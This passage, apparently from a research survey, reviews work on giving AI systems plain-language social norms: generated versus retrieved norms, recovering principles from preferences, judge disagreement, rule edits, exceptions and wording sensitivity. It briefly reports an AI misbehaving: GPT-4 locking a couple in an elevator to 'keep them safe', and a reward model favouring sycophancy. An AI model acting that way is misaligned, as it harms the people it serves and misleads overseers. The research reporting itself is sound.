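Instead of searching for a norm, a system can have a model write one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, trained one language model to do only this. A second model, the responder, receives the user's question together with the generated norms and writes the answer. The researchers never change the responder's weights. If *x* is the question, G the generator and R the responder, the process is:

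norms = G(x)

answer = R(x, norms)

For example, when a user asks for advice about sunscreen, the responder on its own discusses sunscreen. With generated norms, it also mentions what local people expect visitors to wear.

The training data began with 610 "seeds", short statements of cultural norms from 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, turned the seeds into three types of scenario. In a prospective scenario, nobody has acted yet. In an adherence scenario, someone follows the norm, and in a violation scenario, someone breaks it. With the blender norm, a person might be wondering whether to make a smoothie at 5am, waiting until the roommate wakes up, or already running the blender. The generator has to produce the same norm for all three. This should teach it to separate what people are doing from what others expect of them. A model that had mostly seen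 people behaving well could confuse the two.

The 1,290 training examples came from 340 seeds with all three types of scenario and another 270 with only a violation. Most violation examples state which part of the behaviour conflicts with the norm, and some give a reason for the norm.

The seeds for this corpus come from PACT, a dataset that draws on NormAd and another cultural collection, and a language model wrote and reviewed the scenarios. Unlike in older crowdsourced corpora, no crowdworkers wrote rules in response to everyday situations. The experiment is therefore evidence about using written norms to guide a model, but not much about the value of Social Chemistry 101 or NormBank.

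### What the generated norms changed

The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark about cultural norms around the world in which every question has a reference norm. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, listed the claims about norms in each response and marked those that matched the reference. Zhang and colleagues calculated two scores from these lists:

- Coverage is the share of responses with at least one matching claim.
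- Faithfulness is the share of a response's claims that match, averaged over all responses. A response with no claims scores zero.

If a response makes four claims and only one matches the reference, it counts fully towards coverage but scores 25% for faithfulness. The reference describes only one norm, so the other three claims may well be true. "Faithfulness" therefore measures agreement with the reference rather than accuracy about a culture.

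The table gives the results, as percentages, for a small responder, Qwen3.5-4B, with Qwen3.5-9B as the generator. CultureBank is a collection of cultural descriptions from TikTok and Reddit, with 1,885 questions in this test, and SOCIAL is a set of 2,315 multiple-choice questions from social studies.

| Help for the responder | SafeWorld coverage | SafeWorld faithfulness | CultureBank coverage | CultureBank faithfulness | SOCIAL accuracy |
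|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 | 81.3 | 17.2 | 94.0 |
| Norms retrieved by shared words | 50.9 | 30.8 | 45.3 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Norms retrieved by embedding | 49.1 | 27.8 | 50.1 | 15.4 | 93.8 |
| Training the responder instead | 58.8 | 39.1 | 78.7 | 34.9 | 83.5 |
| Untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 | 67.7 | 18.6 | 94.6 |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 | 74.9 | 23.7 | 94.8 |
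| NORMCRAFT | 76.8 | 53.2 | 81.6 | 28.1 | 97.7 |

NORMCRAFT raised SafeWorld coverage by 24.4 points and faithfulness by 21.5. Most of the coverage gain (20.3 points) and just over half of the faithfulness gain (11.7 points) came from having a model with no special training state the norms before the question was answered.

Coverage reached 75.4% when Zhang and colleagues used an untrained copy of the responder as the generator, so the generator's greater size doesn't explain the gain. The small model could already produce many norms that it left out of its direct answers. When the responder instead reasoned freely before answering, coverage rose to only 57.6%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because for 291 of the 483 questions the generator was instructed to identify a norm that the described behaviour violates. This hint may account for part of the gain, and a model in ordinary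 use wouldn't have it.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the user received better advice, and it favours any method that shows the responder sentences about norms, because the responder will tend to repeat them. SOCIAL is a useful check because it has fixed answers. The untrained generator added only 0.6 points on SOCIAL, and training it added another 3.1.

On CultureBank, NORMCRAFT hardly changed coverage. The responder alone scored 81.3% on coverage and 17.2% on faithfulness, which suggests that it gave long answers with many claims, one of which usually matched. The generated norms made the answers more focused. The untrained generator lowered coverage, partly because the researchers scored its unusable outputs as zero.

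Zhang and colleagues also put the same material into the responder's own weights by training it on the generator's scenarios, paired with answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The trained responder had the highest CultureBank faithfulness of all, but its SOCIAL accuracy fell by more than ten points, mainly because it no longer gave multiple-choice answers in the right format. A frozen responder avoids such side effects.

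Human annotators confirmed the main gain on a small sample, but not the advantage of training. Two annotators scored 200 responses to 50 SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had written each one. Coverage was 51% for the responder alone, 73% for NORMCRAFT and 75% for the untrained generator with three examples in its prompt. Faithfulness was 27.5%, 45.8% and 47.6%. With only 50 questions, the gap between the last two systems is far too small to matter. The 95% interval for the difference in coverage runs from 14 points in favor of the untrained generator to 10 points in favor of NORMCRAFT, so it is still unclear whether training on 1,290 examples works better than putting three well-chosen ones in the prompt.

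The same generator improved SafeWorld coverage for all 14 responders that Zhang and colleagues tried, with gains of 13.5 to 36.4 points. In the Qwen family, the smallest models gained most, and the largest, with 27 billion parameters, got slightly worse on SOCIAL, falling from 99.3% to 98.9%. This trend gives some reason to expect smaller gains for the best current models, which are far larger than any of these responders. Strong models are also good generators. Used as the generator, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 84.3% SafeWorld coverage without any norm training, although its faithfulness was lower than NORMCRAFT's.

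### Retrieved or generated?

In this experiment, retrieving norms gave the responder no gain on SafeWorld and cut its CultureBank coverage from 81.3% to 45.3%. Faithfulness fell too, so shorter answers alone can't explain the drop. The irrelevant norms seem to have steered the responder away from things it would otherwise have got right. Giving the retrieved norms to the untrained generator also lowered both SafeWorld scores, although the generator could in principle have ignored the bad ones.

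But the search covered only 2,016 short statements, all taken from the generator's 1,290 training examples, and the right norm for many questions was probably not among them. The result doesn't show how well retrieval would work with the 292,000 RoTs of Social Chemistry 101, which are much more likely to include a suitable rule but also include many more unsuitable ones. In the Moral Integrity Corpus comparison, which used about 90,000 RoTs, retrieval was only moderately worse than the best generator.

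Generated norms are harder to inspect than stored ones, which these scores don't measure. Critics can read a stored collection in advance, but they can't see a generated norm until the model is given a case. They can dispute the norm then, but the reason the generator wrote it lies in the generator's weights, as with Delphi. NORMCRAFT also can't resolve conflicts between norms, and it gives no reliable indication of confidence that would help a reader spot a wrong one.

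Stored norms are also easier to correct than generated ones. An owner who wants quiet until 7am can change one line in a stored collection, and the change applies whenever the search finds that line. A generator may write "5am" for one description of the kitchen and "before dawn" for another, and correcting either sentence doesn't affect the next one it writes, because there is no stored line to change.

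## Can a reader predict a model's behaviour from its written rules?

An owner who changes "5am" to "7am" in a stored norm wants the model's behaviour to change too, and someone who objects to a norm needs to know whether it affects any decisions. The most direct tests of the link between written rules and behaviour use constitutions, which are short lists of principles that developers use to train a chatbot or to guide it at run time. The results apply to norm corpora only by analogy, because the lists tested mostly have between 10 and 100 entries, while Social Chemistry 101 has 292,000, and they describe good answers from a chatbot rather than everyday manners. Problems that appear with ten rules will probably be worse with thousands, and a method that works for ten may not work for a corpus.

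### Recovering rules from choices

Developers often train chatbots on preference data, for which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The data record which answer won, but not why. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to recover the reasons as a list of principles. Their method reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and a model judges answers by them. It has five steps:

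1. A language model sees two answers and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles by their embeddings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs of answers, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
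5. The software keeps the principles whose votes best match people's choices, and drops any that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs.

To test the finished list, the researchers give it to a language model and have it judge new pairs. If *p* stands for people's choices and *p(M, c)* for the choices that model *M* makes with list *c*, the goal is to find the list that maximises

agreement(p, p(M, c)), with at most n principles in c

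where agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two make the same choice.

This score measures how well a list predicts choices, not how well it explains them. Every principle starts as the model's guess, made after seeing a choice, about the reason for it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two chatbot answers both politely ask what this means. An annotator preferred the longer answer because the shorter one asked the user to rephrase the question in English, which the annotator found dismissive. From the choice alone, the obvious guess would be that people like detail.

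A list of principles can predict people's choices even if it gets their reasons wrong. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, ran the method on the same conversations with two language models. One produced principles about understanding the user's concern and the context of relationships, while the other produced principles about inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cashflow. The two lists predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices, compared with 50% for guessing. At most one of them can be close to people's actual reasons, and a reader can't tell from the scores which one is, if either.

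### What the language model adds to the list

A list of principles doesn't determine what to do when they conflict. Usually, a language model reads the whole list and picks an answer, so nobody can see how it resolved the conflicts. Clifford and colleagues call the component that makes the final decision the executor, and tried replacing the language model in that role with explicit rules. One was a majority vote, which picks the side with more principles. Another was a priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies. They also tried a decision tree, which applies a learned sequence of tests to the votes, and LightGBM, which combines many small trees.

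The researchers used three sets of preference data, six language models and 30 principles per list. They also tried refining the principles. The software discarded weak candidates early, and a language model rewrote mediocre ones based on where they had failed. The table gives average percentages on new pairs.

| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with language model, original | Agreement with language model, refined |
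|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| LightGBM | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

The language model and the majority vote used the same original principles but made different choices for more than a quarter of the pairs. The language model was also more accurate. It may have ignored bad principles (one list included a preference for answers with "more specific hashtags") or added criteria of its own. In either case, the list doesn't fully explain its choices.

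Refining the principles nearly closed the accuracy gap between the two executors. This is encouraging, because anyone can check a majority vote by counting. But the executors still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs, so a reader who knows the list of principles and its average accuracy often can't predict a particular choice. Also, only the last step of the majority vote is transparent, since a language model still determines each principle's vote.

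Even an explicit rule can be hard to read in the wrong format. People can state a majority vote rule in one sentence, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number *d* of principles exactly. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 endpoints.

Majority voting would also be a poor way to settle conflicts between rules of thumb. For the woman who asked her boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex, the result would depend on how many workers happened to write a rule on each side.

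### Two readers of the same rule

Clifford and colleagues also had the six language models apply the same principles to the same pairs. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time. Clifford and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the text. However, when a single model applied the same principle twice, it voted the same way both times in only 80.5% of cases. About 70% of the disagreement between models (19.5 of 27.8 points) could therefore come from inconsistency within individual models. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73.0%.

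Vague rules make a model's behaviour harder to predict. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. They had five other models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules in more than 85%. One of those two requires an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The judges presumably differed on whether an answer that never mentions humanity, such as one about spreadsheets, complies.

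The same model could also reach opposite verdicts depending on whether He and colleagues told it to read a rule narrowly or broadly. When all five judges used the same reading strategy, they usually disagreed less on the five most disputed rules, although the best strategy depended on the rule. This problem should be smaller for RoTs. "It's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping" leaves some room for interpretation, but far less than a rule about humanity's benefit.

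Checking compliance with a longer, more detailed document is difficult too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models whether chatbot answers complied with OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.42, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The questions forced a choice between two values, so agreement on everyday questions is probably higher. *SpecEval* (2025) found that some judge models were consistently stricter than others, and that two of them slightly favoured their own answers.

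People don't reliably make the choices that a sensible list of principles would predict, either. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge which of two answers each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted for 15% to 20% of pairs. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, human annotators chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in another. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is harsh, because the annotators weren't working from those principles and may have had good reasons that the list omits. GPT-4o's own choices went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but GPT-4o had also judged what the principles favoured.

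### Changing a rule and measuring the result

The best way to find out whether a rule influences a model is to change the rule, keep everything else the same and compare the results. Findeis and colleagues did this by reversing every choice in a set of preference data and deriving principles from the reversed choices. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without these principles and 66% with them. On a larger sample, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles therefore made GPT-4o act against its usual preferences most of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than guessing when given the same lists, although a reader who saw only the lists would have predicted the same behaviour from both models.

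In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the ethical instructions given to ten open models before they answered 400 clinical dilemmas. The models received either no ethical text, the American Medical Association's principles, guidance from the World Health Organization, or a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 for respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just.

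The WHO text stresses patients' autonomy and fair access to care, so a careful reader could have predicted that scores for autonomy and justice would rise, as they did in nine of the ten models. The reader would have been wrong about the tenth, Llama-3-8B, whose scores fell on all four principles, lowering its average from 1.57 to 1.25. The safety prompt was also less effective than its wording suggests, raising the score for avoiding harm in only five models, partly because these scores were already high without it.

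Bell and colleagues trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on different lists of ten principles. They derived the first list from people's choices alone and the second from people's stated reasons and general values. The two copies scored 62.1% and 62.4% on a test of general knowledge and were also very similar on a test of social bias. On 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, however, researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of answers from the first copy and 11% from the second.

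People would have had trouble predicting this difference by reading one principle at a time. When 50 people rated the principles individually, how much they personally agreed with them didn't differ significantly between the two lists. Of another 51 people who compared the complete lists, 41 preferred the one based on reasons and values. A missing safety rule is easy to overlook when each rule on the page seems reasonable. Approving each entry in a norm corpus separately therefore doesn't amount to approving the whole corpus.

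### Editing one rule's weight

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested something closer to editing a single norm. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 rubric items, each of which describes one behaviour and how to score it. One item, for example, measures whether an answer overstates its certainty. They used 89 of the items, mainly those on which the answers in their experiments differed enough to be informative. The reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is a weighted sum:

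reward(x, y) = β₁s₁(x, y) + β₂s₂(x, y) + … + β₈₉s₈₉(x, y)

Each *s* is the answer's score on one item, and each β is that item's weight. The researchers had a language model rank answers with the constitution as its guide, then fitted the initial weights to best predict those rankings. They then changed selected weights by hand, picked the answer with the highest reward for each prompt, and trained the model on those answers. The prompts and candidate answers stayed the same, so differences between the trained models came from the changed weights.

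The edits worked as intended on all three models tested, which had between 12 and 20 billion parameters. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made the models' answers more conservative, even on seven topics left out of training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made answers more helpful and also more harmful, which was predictable because the prompts were chosen so that the more helpful answer was less safe. Side effects were fairly small, although a higher weight on helpfulness also made some models more liberal.

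When Gemma, one of the experiment's three models, ranked answers under Anthropic's constitution, the fitted weight on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was positive. The constitution discourages sycophancy, so someone who had read only that document would have predicted the opposite. Because sycophancy had its own item, Gaebler and colleagues could see the mistake and replace the reward with a penalty. The retrained models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

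This is good evidence that people can edit plain-language rules with the expected effect, but the result depended on numerical weights, which RoTs lack. The researchers also tested only a few of the 89 items, and each edit required retraining. The models chose from a fixed set of answers, so they could not search for loopholes in the wording of the items.

A more cautious approach is to measure each edit's effect before accepting it, so that nobody has to predict the effect from the wording. In *MAC* (2026), a language model rewrites one rule at a time, and the system uses results on separate test data to decide which edits to reject.

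Tracing a bad decision back to a rule is harder than changing a known rule. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model saw a failure caused by a faulty rule planted in an AI agent's instructions, then revised the instructions. In 44% of cases, the revision fixed at least half of the failures caused by that rule, compared with 16% for rules unrelated to the failure the model had seen. Seeing the failure therefore helped the model find the cause. Yet none of its 18 written diagnoses of failures caused by the planted rules identified a rule as wrong, even though some of the revisions worked. A model's written explanation can therefore be a poor guide to which rule mattered.

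A rule can also influence a decision without determining it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models whose actions depart from their own moral judgments. In one of them, OLMo-3, naming the relevant norm in a sentence had about a third of the effect of having the model reason about what was at stake before acting. If a system logs only the norm in its prompt, a reader may see one cause of the decision but miss most of what produced it.

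### The argument over readable rules

The best argument for plain rules is that they let people without technical training object to a system. A parent who couldn't dispute a number in a neural network can dispute a sentence about how a tutor should treat children. Bell and colleagues recruited ordinary people online, and several noticed that one list addressed false information and the other didn't. They could raise this without predicting any answers, just as people can oppose a law without knowing how every judge will apply it. The sycophancy result also supports this argument, because the researchers could name the fault in plain words and then correct it.

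Critics reply that readers may only think they understand the rules. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that someone must still decide which facts matter and which principle gives way. If a model or an unseen annotator makes those decisions, publishing the principles can create an "illusion of alignment". Buyl and colleagues warn of "alignment-washing" for the same reason. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 played an elevator operator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a passenger said the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. Few readers would have predicted that from the law, even though it is easy to understand.

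The critics are right that a sentence alone often can't settle a difficult case. Formal rules partly share this problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as *neighbourAsleep*. The objection also applies much more strongly to "benefit humanity" than to a rule about noise at night.

Examples can narrow the range of interpretations. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing written principles with human decisions on varied cases, much as courts build up precedents. Social Chemistry 101 does this in a rudimentary way by linking each rule of thumb to the situation that prompted it. But one situation doesn't show where a rule stops applying, so the blender norm would need several decided cases.

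Razeghi adds that auditors should test models by having them write their own answers. Many tests instead have the model choose between two prepared answers, so they can't show how often it would refuse, ask a question or do something else that nobody thought to include.

### Who can review 292,000 rules?

At ten seconds per rule of thumb, one person would need about 811 hours, or 20 working weeks, to read Social Chemistry 101 once, so a small team could do it. Checking the rules for conflicts would be much harder, because 292,000 rules form about 43 billion pairs, and some conflicts appear only in particular situations.

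Random sampling can reveal common faults but easily misses rare ones. A random sample of 1,000 rules of thumb would estimate the share of objectionable rules to within about three percentage points. But if one rule in 10,000 were dangerous, the corpus would contain about 29 dangerous rules, and the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

Reviewers can find the cases most likely to cause trouble by using software to compare several models' answers. To test OpenAI's specification, Zhang and colleagues had language models write more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, then looked for those on which 12 chatbots gave very different answers. When OpenAI's five models disagreed strongly, all five failed a check of compliance with the specification 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% when they disagreed little. Many of these failures came from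 contradictions or ambiguities in the specification. Auditors of a norm corpus could give several models the same norms and read only the norms behind the cases where the models' answers differ. They would still miss a bad norm that every model applied in the same way.

A shorter list would be easier to review. Clifford and colleagues found little improvement in accuracy beyond 20 to 30 principles, and in one dataset extra principles made the majority vote worse because weak ones outvoted better ones. But they were predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is a narrower task than covering everyday norms. Thirty principles could hardly cover behaviour in libraries, at funerals, in dentists' offices and with blenders without becoming as vague as the rules that divided the judges in the study by He and colleagues.

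A system that retrieves norms at run time can keep the large collection and log the few entries it uses for each decision. Someone with a complaint could then read perhaps five sentences instead of 292,000. The log would help them challenge a bad norm that the system used, but not find a good one that the search missed.

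## Do plain-language norms break less easily than formal ones?

The clearest advantage of plain-language norms over formal ones is that they don't depend on a fixed list of propositions. For example, "It's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping" covers leaf blowers, bagpipes and loud appliances that haven't been invented yet.

### From words to the scene

A robot still has to connect the words of a norm to what it perceives. With a formal vocabulary, an engineer knows which detectors to build and can test them one at a time. A norm in English can mention anything, so the robot needs a general model that can use a view of a kitchen to answer whatever question the norm raises, such as whether somebody is asleep next door. When that model makes a mistake, an engineer can't trace it to a missing vocabulary entry. The planners that Zhao and colleagues tested in simulated scenes seem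 to have failed this way, by overlooking facts that made a norm apply.

Most research doesn't test whether a model can notice the facts a norm depends on. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Nearly all of them gave the model a scenario in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Only one made the model find those facts in a raw stream of information, and only five used anything other than text. A model that reads "Ann runs the blender at 5am while her flatmate is asleep" is given the facts it needs to apply the norm. In a real kitchen, it would have to notice the closed bedroom door among irrelevant details such as the dishes and the unopened post.

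Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether irrelevant detail makes it harder for models to identify the relevant facts in moral scenarios. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and members of the public answered questions about the scenarios, and nearly 600 people then compared pairs of answers. On 12 scenarios adapted from earlier papers, no model did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant facts, and four did better. On 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant detail, three of the six did significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest gap, with answers that would win about 41% of comparisons with a person's.

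That gap is modest. The researchers compared the models with the best human answer to each scenario, which set a harder standard, but they did so in both experiments, so this can't explain the change between them. Professional philosophers scored no higher than the public, which is a better reason for caution. Either philosophers have no special skill at this, or raters' preferences are a crude measure of it.

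### Norms as generics

An RoT is a generic, like "dogs bark", so the reader has to supply its exceptions. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* lists common errors that models make when they reason about generics step by step. One is to treat the generic as a universal rule and any exception as a counterexample. Another is to reject a sensible default conclusion because it isn't logically guaranteed. With the blender norm, the first error could lead a model to abandon the norm altogether on hearing about the travellers who are all awake at 5am. The second could stop it from ever applying the norm, because an exception is always possible.

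To collect exceptions, Rudinger and colleagues gave crowdworkers about 10,000 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101. For each rule, five workers each wrote one fact to follow "especially if…" and another to follow "unless…". For "You should help your family with funeral expenses", a strengthening fact was "They have asked you to chip in" and a weakening one was "You are not financially stable to help out". The dataset has about 49,000 strengthening facts and 46,000 weakening ones.

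After training on this data, RoBERTa could tell whether a new fact strengthened or weakened a norm 86.2% of the time, close to people's 87.6%. But it was right 71.6% of the time when it saw the fact without the norm, compared with 51.6% for always giving the more common answer. Workers evidently wrote their "unless" facts in a recognisable style, so part of the score comes from detecting that style rather than understanding exceptions.

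Thinking of an exception is harder than recognising one, and it is closer to what a robot needs to do. GPT-2 XL wrote facts that had the intended effect 68% of the time, compared with 87% for people. One generated exception was that pointing out someone's weight problem is rude unless you are a nutritionist. Another generated fact, "You are trying to save the life of a child", was supposed to strengthen "It is wrong to kill an animal" but weakened it. These models often generated a relevant fact but failed to distinguish whether it supported or weakened the norm. For about a third of the norms, GPT-2 gave the same sentence as both a reason for the norm and an exception to it, and BART did so for 97.5%.

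Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, used models to write exceptions on a larger scale. They started with actions from Social Chemistry 101, such as setting a fire, which the corpus lists as dangerous. Setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. It is fine when you're camping, unless you're camping in a field of dry grass, where the fire is likely to burn out of control. Because exceptions can have their own exceptions, Rao and colleagues object to NormBank's fixed categories of condition and allow any phrase as a context.

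GPT-3 wrote the first contexts, and a classifier trained on human ratings discarded the poor ones. The researchers trained a smaller model on the rest, then had it generate more training data for itself, which they filtered in the same way. People judged 56% of GPT-3's contexts valid and 71% of the final small model's. The released dataset, which passed a stricter filter, has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions, and people judged 85.9% of a sample valid. Even if all were valid, five contexts per action would cover only the most obvious circumstances.

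### Asking for the missing fact

A system that can't list every exception to a norm can still ask about a particular case. Offering someone a cup of coffee is usually kind, but not if that person is a toddler. The answer to "Who did you offer it to?" could therefore change someone's judgment, while the answer to "When did you offer it?" probably wouldn't. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to ask questions whose answers could change the judgment.

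Crowdworkers first wrote five questions for each of 6,425 situations, and a language model learned to imitate them. The researchers then improved it by reinforcement learning, in five steps:

1. The model asks a question about a situation.
2. A second model invents two answers, one that should strengthen the usual judgment and one that should weaken it.
3. A third model merges each answer with the situation into a single description.
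4. Delphi estimates the probability that each description is bad, okay or good.
5. The question earns a higher reward the more Delphi's two estimates differ.

The reward is

r = JSD(P_weaker, P_stronger)

where each P is one of Delphi's sets of three probabilities. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart.

For 44% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, human raters could think of both an answer that would support their judgment and one that would reverse it. The figure was 34% for the same model before reinforcement learning, and 37% for a system that always asked a question beginning with "why". Motives evidently matter in many moral situations, so "why" is a good question even without any information about the case.

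Using Delphi as the judge had a drawback, because some facts that changed its verdict apparently wouldn't have changed a person's. A rival method generated many questions and kept the one whose imagined answers divided Delphi most. Its answers reversed Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but it scored only 35% with human raters.

Few researchers have tested whether a model can tell when it needs more information. Snoswell and colleagues found only three papers out of 69 that did, and they name ClarifyDelphi as the clearest example. For a household robot, asking can also cause a problem, because saying "Is anyone asleep?" at 5am may wake people.

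### Same act, different words

Soon after Delphi went online, visitors began looking for descriptions that produced strange verdicts. The philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan, writing for the Carnegie Council, report its verdicts on spending different sums on Christmas presents for one's children. Spending $15 was "reasonable", $15,000 and $15 million were both "okay", and $15 billion was "wasteful". The answers get harsher as the sum rises, but it is odd that multiplying $15,000 by a thousand made no difference. An early version of Delphi also condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children, presumably because "violently" usually appears in descriptions of something worse.

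Larger models had similar trouble at first. *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022) describes a prompting method with which GPT-3 beat people on part of the ETHICS dataset, although small changes to the examples could reverse its answers. *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, a later update by Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 got most of the reworded scenarios right. But it answered that one inch to the right of the bridge of the nose, where the eye is, was a safe place to poke someone. People also made many mistakes on these scenarios, often because they misread them.

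A much larger test used models from 2024 and 2025. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 full-length posts from r/AmITheAsshole and had another model rewrite them without changing the underlying conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault. The table shows how often their verdicts changed, averaged across the four models.

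| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same post again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "everyone says I was right" | 10.8% |
| The point of view or style of narration | 24.3% |
| The model explains before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

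Small edits had no more effect than asking the same question again, so these models were largely no longer sensitive to minor changes in wording. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang, had a much larger effect. So did changing the instructions, which contain no information about the dispute. This last result is the least reliable, because another model had to convert free-form advice into a verdict, and two people doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

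In one post, a man says he questioned his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey because caffeine makes her anxious, and asks whether he was wrong. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed him. The new sentence reveals something about his attitude, but his actions are the same in both versions.

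Close cases like this account for much of the instability. Under the rewrites, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that only the other person was at fault. Most everyday norms about noise and queues are probably nearer the stable end. Longer reasoning didn't eliminate the instability, since four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. Newer, stronger models may be steadier.

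A model can also fail by giving the same verdict when the meaning has changed, as Delphi did with the presents. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, edited 30 descriptions of actions so that they looked similar but meant something different. People and GPT-4o-mini rated both versions, with negative numbers for immoral actions:

| Original and edited action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
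|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |

A reader could mistake "shave" for a typo, and few people would have an opinion on the example about elderly mosquitoes. The failure on the debts example is harder to excuse, because the edited sentence is ordinary and describes parents who may be letting their children go hungry. GPT-4o-mini did respond to some other edits, and it was a small model even when it was new. But an owner who changes one word of a norm, say from "5am" to "7am", relies on the model to respond to exactly this kind of difference.

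### Which mug?

None of these experiments on wording gave the model a written norm to apply. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) did, using a dataset called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context). Each scene has several objects and an ambiguous request. If someone says "hand me the mug" when one mug is clean and two are dirty, they probably want the clean one if they are serving drinks and a dirty one if they are washing up.

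SNIC has nine categories. Seven depend on a single norm, such as serving with clean items, cleaning dirty ones, not serving with decorative ones, or not cleaning something someone is still using. The other two involve a conflict. When tidying, for example, the robot should deal with a hazard such as a broken plate before dirty items. The researchers wrote 120 scenes and had 210 people say which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object received the most votes or tied for the most, then used software to vary the objects and settings to produce 9,000 scenes.

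The experiment tested 12 models with three kinds of input: the description alone, the description plus a version in formal logic, and both of these plus a list of all the norms. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Description | With formal version | With formal version and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3 2B | 27.5 | 46.7 | 60.7 |
| Granite-3 8B | 47.8 | 46.1 | 70.0 |
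| Phi-3 3.8B | 40.6 | 37.6 | 70.9 |
| Phi-3 14B | 53.6 | 51.5 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 54.0 | 38.7 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.5 | 46.6 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 43.4 | 45.2 | 69.9 |
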